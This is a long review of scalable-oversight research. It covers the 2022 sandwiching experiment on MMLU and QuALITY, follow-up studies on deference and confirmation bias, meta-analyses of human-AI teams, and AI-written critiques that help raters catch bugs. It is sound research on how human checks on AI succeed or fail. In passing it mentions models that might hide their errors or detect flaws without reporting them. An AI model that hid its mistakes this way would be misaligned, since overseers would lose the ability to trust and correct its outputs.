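# Whether AI-assisted human oversight keeps working for stronger models and for tasks without ground truth

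## The 2022 experiment and the question it left open

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems with methods meant to stay reliable when the systems outperform their supervisors. It is a problem because developers steer today's models largely by human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that remains effective "past the point that models start to achieve broadly human-level performance". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the problem as supervising systems more intelligent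 than humans.

Much of the research concerns training, but the same difficulty arises in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer.

A patient asks a chatbot whether she can safely add a common painkiller to her blood pressure tablets. The model tells her that she can, and gives reasons. Whether the combination is safe for her is the ground truth, the correct answer to the task, whether or not anyone can find it out. To score her decision, a researcher would need a reference answer, a recorded answer against which an experiment scores judgements, such as the verdict of a panel of doctors. The reference answer usually agrees with the ground truth, but a panel can be wrong, and so can an exam key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of questions from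 a widely used exam benchmark by hand and found errors in a share too large to ignore.

The patient has neither the correct answer nor access to the panel, but she can question the model, ask where it got its information, and check whether its answers are consistent. An experiment can measure whether this checking helps if the experimenter has a reference answer and the patient does not.

### Sandwiching

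In 2022 no model outperformed people across the board, so nobody could directly test human oversight of one. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had suggested a substitute the year before, which she called sandwiching. Some models already knew more about certain subjects than most people but less than specialists. An experimenter could test whether non-specialists could get results from such a model that satisfied the specialists.

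In Bowman and colleagues' setup, the non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill. The model has most of what they lack but does not reliably use it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little extra training or a few worked examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does badly when someone simply asks. The experts have both the skill and the good will, and they grade the result.

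Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated studies, debunked ones and a great deal of amateur opinion from social media. The question was whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Bowman and colleagues suggest asking the same question in many different ways and accepting only the answers that the model gives every time and supports with reasonable-sounding arguments, but they add that this could fail.

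The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, check its behavior and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then evaluate the result and compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. By the end, they should know whether such methods are good enough for the task and, if not, how often they fail and how harmful the failures would be.

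The experts have to stay out of the inner loop because it imitates a situation in which the model outperforms every specialist and nobody can correct its supervisors. A hint from a clinician or a page from a textbook would let the non-experts succeed with help that will not be available once models are that capable. Bowman and colleagues ultimately hope to find a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, with no expert feedback.

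Cotra thought such a method would carry over to models above the expert level. If the same tools work in several domains and for supervisors of several levels of ability, she argued, there is no particular reason to expect them to stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That is a reasonable bet for a small increase in ability, but the argument gives much weaker support for a large one.

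### The experiment and its scores

Cotra's proposal was untested until Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a small version of it. Researchers had already proposed several elaborate oversight methods, including debate, in which two models argue before a judge, but Bowman's team chose the simplest method available and let people chat with the model.

The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which Anthropic had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which call for specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY tests the understanding of texts of about 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues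 allowed participants only five minutes, while the model had the whole text in its context from the start.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each benchmark. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without outside help. The screen had a chat pane on one side and the question, four answer options and a five-step confidence scale on the other. The assistant received an MMLU question only if the participant typed it in. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the participant's screen.

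One person in each group did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% against their 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues removed both because they also outperformed the model, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

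For comparison, they tested the model alone in up to three ways. They asked it each question directly, and on MMLU they also tried showing it five solved examples first. In the most elaborate method, the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best one, and the first model used it to answer. They also combined the four participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote. For each option, they multiplied the probabilities that the four people had assigned to it, then chose the option with the highest product. If someone was 60% sure of option B, that counted as 0.60 for B and about 0.13 for each of the others. Someone at 25%, the bottom of the scale, had no influence because all four options got the same probability.

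| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided humans, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted human, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted humans, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

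The average assisted human beat the best model condition by about ten points on both benchmarks, and beat the average unaided human by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the assistant, but they still fell well short of the expert figures of 93.5% on QuALITY and 90% on MMLU. The QuALITY figure was measured on people who worked without the time limit, while the MMLU figure is the benchmark makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score.

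On MMLU, the model had no clear advantage over unaided people. Asked directly, it was exactly as accurate as the average participant, and four unaided people voting together did as well as the model did with 20 chains of reasoning. Only QuALITY had the clear ordering that the sandwiching design calls for. The sample was also small. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of a little over four points for one person, and averaging over four people who answer the same questions reduces it only partly. A gain of ten points is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

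Pooling answers by vote added nine points for assisted humans on QuALITY and hardly anything for unaided ones. On MMLU, it added nearly nine points for unaided humans and under three for assisted ones. One possible explanation for the MMLU result is that people who take their facts from the same model make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct, but assisted humans also had less room to improve.

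Bowman and colleagues take the ten-point difference as some evidence that the model was misaligned in their sense, since people got better answers out of it than it gave when asked. The inference is shaky, because a team can also beat the model when the person already knows the answer. The paper gives only overall scores for each condition, which do not show whether the better answers drew on the model's knowledge or the person's.

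Confidence rose along with accuracy, from an average of 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Calibration error, the typical gap between how sure people were and how often they were right, shrank from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but grew from 6 to 12 on MMLU. The pooled vote of four assisted humans reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. For a method of oversight, this may be the most worrying number in the paper, because a supervisor has to know which answers to act on.

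### How people used the assistant

The instructions for QuALITY warned participants that anyone who just asked the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right. They suggested asking it for quotations, arguments for and against an option, and criticism of its own replies. They also explained that the reset button was there because the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake often affected everything after it.

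On MMLU, people reset the chat twice per question on average. Many first asked for definitions and single facts without showing the assistant the question, so that a wrong answer would not bias their own thinking. In one question, a deed restricted how buyers could subdivide farmland, and participants had to choose which of four legal terms described the restriction. One participant described the case, and the assistant answered "restrictive covenant", which was not an option. After a reset, the participant asked what each of the four terms meant and which would fit a limit on lot sizes. After another reset, the participant entered the full question with all four options. The last two attempts both led to "negative covenant", the correct answer.

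Another tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and to look for hesitation or contradiction in the answers. People also learned to rely on the assistant for facts but to distrust its arithmetic and longer arguments. The assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant had spotted a real mistake but did harm when the participant had misunderstood.

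Under the five-minute limit, conversations about QuALITY were shorter and almost nobody used the reset button. People asked the assistant for a passage that contained the answer, then searched the text for it. When the assistant paraphrased, a distinctive word in its reply (one participant mentions "radium gun") was often enough to find the right place. This check is much stronger than any available on MMLU, because the text is on the screen and the assistant cannot alter it. That may explain why calibration improved on QuALITY and got worse on MMLU.

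The assistant helped less with questions of interpretation, such as what message a story carried or why a reader would not want to live on its planet. One participant wrote that the more open the question was, the more the assistant seemed to invent things or "latch on to very weak concepts in the text". A quotation seldom settles questions like these, though it can settle a factual one, such as whether a character went to a party.

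The paper also includes a conversation that went wrong. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant tested each answer in a fresh conversation, a method that had worked elsewhere. The assistant rejected the laissez-faire style, adding that groups under a democratic leader had been the most productive. It also rejected the authoritarian style, confidently explaining that involving people in decisions motivates them. The participant chose the democratic style, but the answer key lists the authoritarian one. Starting fresh conversations exposes a model that is guessing, because its answers vary, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency makes the error more convincing.

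### What the experiment left out

Bowman and colleagues depart from Cotra's design in two ways, which they call relaxations. First, the model was static, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it. Second, the non-experts ended up with a set of answers instead of the model that performs well by itself that the full design would produce. They think this matters little, since developers could use answers of this quality to train the model further.

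They also used an existing answer key in place of experts. This made the experiment cheap, but without experts they could not establish how well the same model would have performed under the best possible supervision. It also limited the study to questions with a key, in this case multiple-choice questions with four options. These are very different from the fuzzy tasks for which Cotra had wanted sandwiching, such as giving advice or summarising research, which have no clear criteria for a good result.

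The paper gives six reasons for not relying on the method with more capable systems, and these relaxations come first. Another is that the participants saw the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues included this feedback so that participants could learn which tactics worked, but it seems to have taught them little, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the assisted questions to the second. Still, it removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, deciding without any feedback that a method has become reliable enough to use. The patient with the blood-pressure tablets gets no such feedback on the chatbot's answers, and nobody has told her how often it is wrong.

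Excluding the two strongest participants also made it harder to see cases in which the assistant doesn't help. Bowman and colleagues accept this because the sandwiching setup required it. They also concede that conversation brings out only what an RLHF-trained model will say when asked, which may leave out much of what it knows. They think confident errors, like the one about Lewin, rule the method out for high-stakes decisions.

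Their last reason is that multiple-choice tests are common on the web, so training had to some extent prepared the model for this task, whereas oversight will matter most on work unlike anything in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) supports this worry. It reports signs of contamination, meaning prior exposure to the test material, for 13.8% of MMLU questions. Changing the surface form of questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of seven points.

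### Stronger models and missing keys

In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed the best open model at 90.6% on MMLU, with four models ranked above it. On QuALITY, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, measured 91.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it had the whole text. Even with some allowance for contamination, models alone now do better on both benchmarks than the assisted humans of 2022 did. On MMLU they have also reached the estimate for experts, so the sandwich design no longer has experts who outperform the model. Researchers can look for harder tests, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models now reach near-top scores within months on evaluations meant to stay challenging for years.

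The 2022 experiment had only one assistant, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasts when the model is much stronger than the person. That assistant was wrong on about a third of the questions even at its best, and many of its mistakes showed up as contradictions or as quotations that were not in the text. A model that is wrong on one question in ten gives a careful person fewer mistakes to find, and the remaining ones may look more like the answer about Lewin than like a slip in arithmetic. Every correct answer that the person talks themselves out of also cancels one mistake that they catch.

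The other open question is what to do when there is no answer key. People ask models for legal strategies, research plans and judgements about a piece of writing, and reasonable experts disagree about which answers are good. The only evidence from 2022 on anything like this is the participants' complaint about questions of interpretation, and even those questions had one option marked correct. The same experiment on a research plan would produce one set of judgements made with help and another made without, but there would be no score for deciding which set was better.

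## How a gain is measured and where the 2022 gain came from

The assisted participants in 2022 scored higher than they did without help and higher than the model did alone. The comparison with the model is the one that matters for oversight, because if assisted people are still less accurate than the model, anyone who only wants good answers can use the model alone. Whether the gain persists with stronger models depends on what the people contributed, and a simple explanation can account for the MMLU result without assuming they had any skill at judging the model's answers.

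### Three gains and what limits them

Studies of human-AI teams can report three gains. The gain over the unaided human shows whether the AI helped the person, and the gain over the model alone shows whether the person added anything. The gain over the better single source compares the team with whichever of the two is more accurate alone, so it always equals the smaller of the other two gains. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a gain over the unaided human "augmentation" and a gain over the better single source "synergy".

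On QuALITY, assisted participants scored nearly 18 points higher than the model when the researchers asked it directly, and 10 points higher than the model when they used its best of 20 chains of reasoning. The model was the same in both comparisons, but the second method got better answers from it. Prompting the model poorly when it works alone therefore makes the team's gain look larger.

To see how large a gain could be, it helps to sort the questions by who gets them right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities for this, the opportunity Ω and the risk R:

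Ω = Pr(human right, model wrong)

R = Pr(human wrong, model right)

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions. Both get 50 right, only the person gets another 10 right, only the model gets another 25 right, and both miss 15. The person scores 60 and the model 75. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 85. This perfect chooser beats the model by 10 points, the opportunity (Ω), and the person by 25, the risk (R). The gain over whichever scores higher alone is therefore the smaller of the two, min(Ω, R). In general, if B is the share that both get right, the chooser scores B + Ω + R, the model B + R and the person B + Ω.

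The opportunity depends on how much the errors overlap as well as on the two accuracies. If a person scores 60%, a model scores 75%, and the model is right on everything the person knows, even a perfect chooser would score only 75%. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as excess joint error, the share of questions that both miss minus the share they would both miss if their errors were independent. At these accuracies, independent errors would coincide on 40% × 25% = 10% of the questions, leaving an opportunity of 15 points. If both miss 15% instead, the excess joint error is five points and the opportunity falls to 10.

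The correction rate is the share of the model's errors on which the human gives the right answer:

Correction rate = Pr(human right | model wrong)

In the example, the correction rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%. Multiplying it by the model's error rate gives the opportunity. As the model improves, the opportunity shrinks even if people stay just as good at catching its errors. The correction rate can also overstate how well people catch errors, because it counts lucky guesses. On questions with two options, random guessing would correct about half of the model's errors.

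Shi and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can rise while the correction rate collapses. If the person in the example starts copying the model, their score rises from 60 to 75 and their correction rate drops from 40% to zero. Measured by the gain over the unaided human, the help was a success, even though the person has become useless as an overseer.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

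To explain the MMLU result, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that people may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and used the model's answer when they didn't. Because people and models know different things, a team that works this way outperforms both the person and the model alone, even though the person never has to work out whether the model is right.

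Recchia and colleagues put no numbers to the idea, but the scores that Bowman and colleagues published are enough for a rough calculation. Say that people know the answer to a share k of the questions, and that the model has the same accuracy a on the questions they know as on the rest. The team then gets every known question right, plus a share a of the others:

Team accuracy = k + (1 − k)a

Gain over the model = k(1 − a)

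Unaided participants scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they knew the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. The model also scored 57.2% when the researchers asked it directly. If participants had used its answers for every question they didn't know, and it was equally accurate on those questions, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. Assisted participants scored 75.4%.

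| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Share known, after removing lucky guesses | 43 | 31 |
| Predicted team, model asked directly | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Predicted team, model's best of 20 chains | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Observed team | 75.4 | 76.8 |

The close match on MMLU may be partly chance, because each condition had only 100 questions and either human score could easily be off by a few points. It is also unclear which model accuracy belongs in the formula. People who asked the assistant to reason step by step may have got better answers than the bare question produced, but they didn't have the 20 samples or the second model that picked the best one. With the accuracy from the stronger model condition, the formula predicts 80.4%, five points more than people achieved. With either accuracy, people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on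 the rest would account for the whole MMLU gain, without any contribution from cross-examination.

If k stays at 0.43, the gain over the model falls from 18 points for a model with 57.2% accuracy to about 4 points at 90% and about 1 point at 98%. Some of this decline is harmless, because a nearly perfect model makes few errors and the formula assumes people still remove 43% of them.

The constant 43% is the least believable assumption, because it requires people to be as likely to know the answer when the model is wrong as when it is right. An improving model will probably learn common knowledge before obscure knowledge, so a growing share of its remaining errors will be on questions that few people can answer. If people knew the answers to only a tenth of the questions that a 98% accurate model gets wrong, they would add 0.2 percentage points.

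The same assumption may already have failed in 2022. Questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too, and Shi and colleagues found overlapping errors in their 2026 tasks. If errors also overlapped in 2022, people who answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model would have scored below 75.6% on MMLU. Some of the observed score would then have come from something else, perhaps from checking the model's answers. The near-perfect fit could therefore be the result of overestimating the score from knowing and deferring while leaving out a second source of about the same size.

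Knowledge is also rarely all or nothing. The formula ignores the case where someone rules out two of the four options and asks the model about the other two. Other people are sure of wrong answers and will override the model when it is right. Selection also limited the participants' knowledge, because Bowman and colleagues left out the person who scored 84% on MMLU without the model. By the same arithmetic, that person knew about 79% of the answers and would have reached 91% by deferring to the model on the rest. That would have been a gain of seven points over the better single source, which in this case was the person.

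The QuALITY results show that a good fit proves little about the mechanism. Participants had no time to read the whole story, so they could rarely have known an answer the way they might know a historical date. Yet with the stronger model condition, the formula still comes within a point of the observed score. People would produce that score if they fixed about three in ten of the model's errors without changing its right answers, and they could do that by searching the story for a quotation just as well as by using prior knowledge.

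### What the transcripts add

Recchia and colleagues obtained the 2022 conversations and unpublished data from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On MMLU, longer conversations ended in correct answers less often, although one might expect the opposite if cross-examining the assistant was what made people accurate. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest on questions people answered without consulting the assistant. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right, even though resetting was supposed to expose inconsistencies.

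The pattern was stronger in the replication. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports an average of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. Each extra message was associated with 15% lower odds of a right answer. On QuALITY, conversation length was not related to accuracy in either dataset. In the original data, the averages were 4.53 and 4.54 messages.

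One would expect this if people immediately answered the MMLU questions they knew and turned to the model for the rest. Hard questions produce both long conversations and wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that talking to the model was useless. To measure what the conversation contributed, a researcher would need to know how each participant would have answered the same question beforehand, which Bowman and colleagues did not record.

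The transcripts don't fit pure deference very well either. Someone who had decided to defer to the model would only need to ask once, but the MMLU participants typically sent four or five messages and started over twice, so they were clearly trying to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues claim only that knowing and deferring "likely contributed" to the result, and they doubt that the strategy would have helped at all on QuALITY.

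### Questions that people could not answer alone

A better test uses questions that people know almost nothing about. This removes most of the gain that could come from their own knowledge or from deferring to the model, and leaves whatever they gain by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues ran two such experiments.

For the first, they recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked it all the questions in advance, and they gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants first gave a probability for each option without help. Half then read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. Everyone then chatted freely with the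 model, with instructions that recommended the 2022 tactics. Participants were not allowed to search the web. At the end, they gave their probabilities again.

The participants scored 55% unaided, slightly above chance, and 71% with the model's help. That was a gain of 16 points, but it left them significantly below the model's own 75%. Correcting 55% for two-way guessing gives a k of 0.10, so even the crude strategy of answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else would have scored 77.5%.

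Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. This correction rate of 37.5% is below the 50% expected from a coin flip. Their overall score implies that they also ended up without the right answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

Even so, Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that led to corrections and found 40 in which the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In 20 others, the model had given the right answer this time. The remaining 12 included slips, one person who already knew the answer and six who had learned nothing useful. So questioning can expose errors, at least in a model as inconsistent as GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work on a model that repeated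 its mistakes consistently or hid them competently.

When the model was wrong, people who had read the two opposing arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, the group with arguments scored 73% and the group without them scored 69%. Only the group without arguments scored significantly below the model, but the planned test found no significant difference between the two groups' improvement.

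Reading arguments for both sides seems to have worked by making people trust the model less in general. After the chat, someone who started out undecided would typically have given the model's answer a probability of about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Recchia and colleagues had expected the arguments to make people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but found no evidence that they did. General caution is useful when the model is wrong a quarter of the time, and in this experiment it did not clearly reduce accuracy on the questions the model got right. If the model were wrong only one time in fifty, the same caution could prevent very few errors and might lead people to reject many correct answers.

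This study is not a fair rerun of the 2022 experiment. Each participant saw only four questions and spent about seven minutes on each, whereas Bowman's participants worked through 100 with the assistant. People doing a short online task for a fixed fee may also not try very hard.

### Checking an answer and becoming surer of it

The second experiment dealt with some of these weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question and gave them 48 questions from much the same fields over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, read an answer with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that most but not all of the answers were right, and 75% were. Half of the participants also received six questions, written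 by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy. The group with them scored 73% and the group without them 74% (p = 0.19), and neither beat GPT-4. Between the first estimate and the last, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly tripled, but they rose about 15% less in the group with research questions. That group moved less far towards GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, and just as far towards its wrong ones.

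Poor help may be part of the reason. Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer. The disadvantage appeared only in the first wave of participants. In the second, Recchia and colleagues added $15 for each correct answer and let people stop once further searching seemed pointless, and the two groups did about equally well.

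In both groups, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it for 20 minutes, even when it was wrong. This happened despite a bonus for accuracy. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

Psychologists distinguish two biases that could be at work. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief, whether or not that belief came from a machine. The difference matters for oversight because instructions to check more carefully might reduce automation bias, but a person with confirmation bias can check diligently and end up more convinced of what they already believed.

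Recchia and colleagues mainly blame confirmation bias, and the participants' notes support this explanation. One person who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding no objection is weak evidence that an answer is right when the person checking it would be unlikely to recognise one. Another participant deferred to the AI, explaining that the legal question was too difficult and the AI was right more often than not. Deferring for that reason is quite sensible for someone with no other information.

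Bias may be only part of the explanation. Questions that mislead GPT-4 may also mislead an open-minded layperson with a search engine, because the easiest sources to find state the general rule, while the correct answer depends on an exception. One could separate the two explanations by taking the questions GPT-4 got wrong and comparing people who had seen its answer with people who had not.

The extended paper comes close to such a comparison because it includes ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two reached 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Among those who had seen the answers, scores clustered around GPT-4's own 75%. The evidence is weak because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but GPT-4's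 answers seem to have helped the weakest searchers and held back the strongest.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help on two-option questions, and they write that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They recommend that anyone testing an oversight method compare it with simply showing people the model's answer. A method that does no better may be getting its accuracy from people deferring to the model.

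### The wider record of human-AI teams

Research on human-AI teams outside AI safety had already found the same problem. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Teams did better than unaided people by 0.64, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

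The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the same kind of participants used equally accurate AI systems on different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. The hotel scores are close to those in Recchia's experiment with GPT-3.5, where people alone scored 55%, the model 75% and the two together 71%.

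Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement and when to trust the AI's. This would explain how a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two, which simply averaging their abilities could not achieve. It is also discouraging for oversight of stronger models, because people who lost the ability to produce good answers would also lose the ability to choose between their own answers and the AI's.

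The experiments in this meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues note that those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear gain or loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis from the same research group that updates itself as new studies appear, finds a gain of 0.53 over unaided people but still a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The first figure rests on 1,955 comparisons and the second on only 171, because the rest had no score for the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the comparisons therefore can't show whether the person added anything. Results also vary widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

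Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the typical experiment gives people too little chance to learn. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each item. Teams with this feedback tended to do slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (0.12), and teams without it tended to do worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. No experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible.

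Unlike Recchia's participants, Bowman's had this feedback, which might explain part of the difference between the results. But accuracy in the 2022 study hardly improved as participants went along, so any learning must have happened early.

The 2022 result on MMLU fits the wider record reasonably well, since people and the model were equally accurate when the researchers asked the model directly. The QuALITY result doesn't fit, because the model was clearly stronger than people who had five minutes to read, yet people working with the model still beat it by ten points. Those participants could check the assistant against the story in seconds. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes and the whole web, but they could use a page on the law of evidence only if they understood how it applied to the case, which they didn't.

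## Critiques and evidence as help for human raters

GPT-4 gave Recchia's freelancers an answer with reasons, while the 2022 assistant helped people find passages in a story that they could read for themselves. Raters, the people who grade AI outputs, may check an assistant's work or copy it, depending partly on what it shows them.

### What an assistant can show

The simplest help is a verdict, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", which is quick to use but gives the rater nothing to check. A confidence score could help the rater decide when to accept the verdict, provided that the score matches how often the model is right. Reasoning gives the rater steps to check, but a fluent argument for a wrong verdict can also persuade the rater.

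An assistant can also write a critique, which is a list of flaws in the output. Checking a reported flaw is often easier than finding one, but some reported flaws may not exist. Raters can draw their own conclusions from quoted evidence, although the model still selects the quotes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little whether an explanation reveals how the model reached its answer. Fok adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

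An early fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), shows the difference between reading an argument and reading a source. Online workers were given claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages.

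| Accuracy (%) | Claim only | Passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59 | 73 | 74 |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61 | 79 | 87 |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49 | 54 | 35 |

The overall scores for passages and explanations were almost identical, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. This is over-reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. The explanations saved time, since people took one minute per claim with them and two and a half with the passages. Neither group beat ChatGPT, which was right on 78% of the claims. When Si and colleagues showed explanations for both sides, or an explanation together with the passages, over-reliance fell, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone. Each condition had only 16 people, so small differences mean little.

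### Critiques of summaries and code

Researchers at OpenAI began testing critiques as help for raters in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

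People with critiques found about 50% more flaws, mostly by adopting the model's suggestions, and they edited only 15% of the suggestions they adopted. They also rated model-written summaries more strictly, giving an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from people without critiques.

Someone who reports more flaws after reading eight critiques may have accepted a few bad ones, so a longer list of flaws doesn't prove better judgement. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Other people found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged whether each reported flaw was valid, and accepted 71% of those found with critiques and 73% of those found without. The critiques seem to have helped people find more real flaws, with almost no drop in the share of reported flaws judged valid.

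The task was still easy enough for people to do unaided in about ten minutes, and only the planted flaws could be established objectively. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

They also looked at whether critiques keep up as models improve. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own summaries. A test of whether models can describe the flaws they detect was less encouraging. The researchers chose between two summaries by the same model, first using the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed, and then using its critiques, which a person had rated for severity. The estimates picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. On some simpler tasks, such as addition, the critiques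 did better. If a model detects a flaw but cannot or does not describe it, its critiques won't help a human overseer find that flaw.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one. They also tried to ensure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The raters who compared critiques therefore knew about at least one real bug in each of these programs.

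CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Their reviews were shorter, and they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. A person had already caught each of these errors, so they were probably easier to find than the errors people miss.

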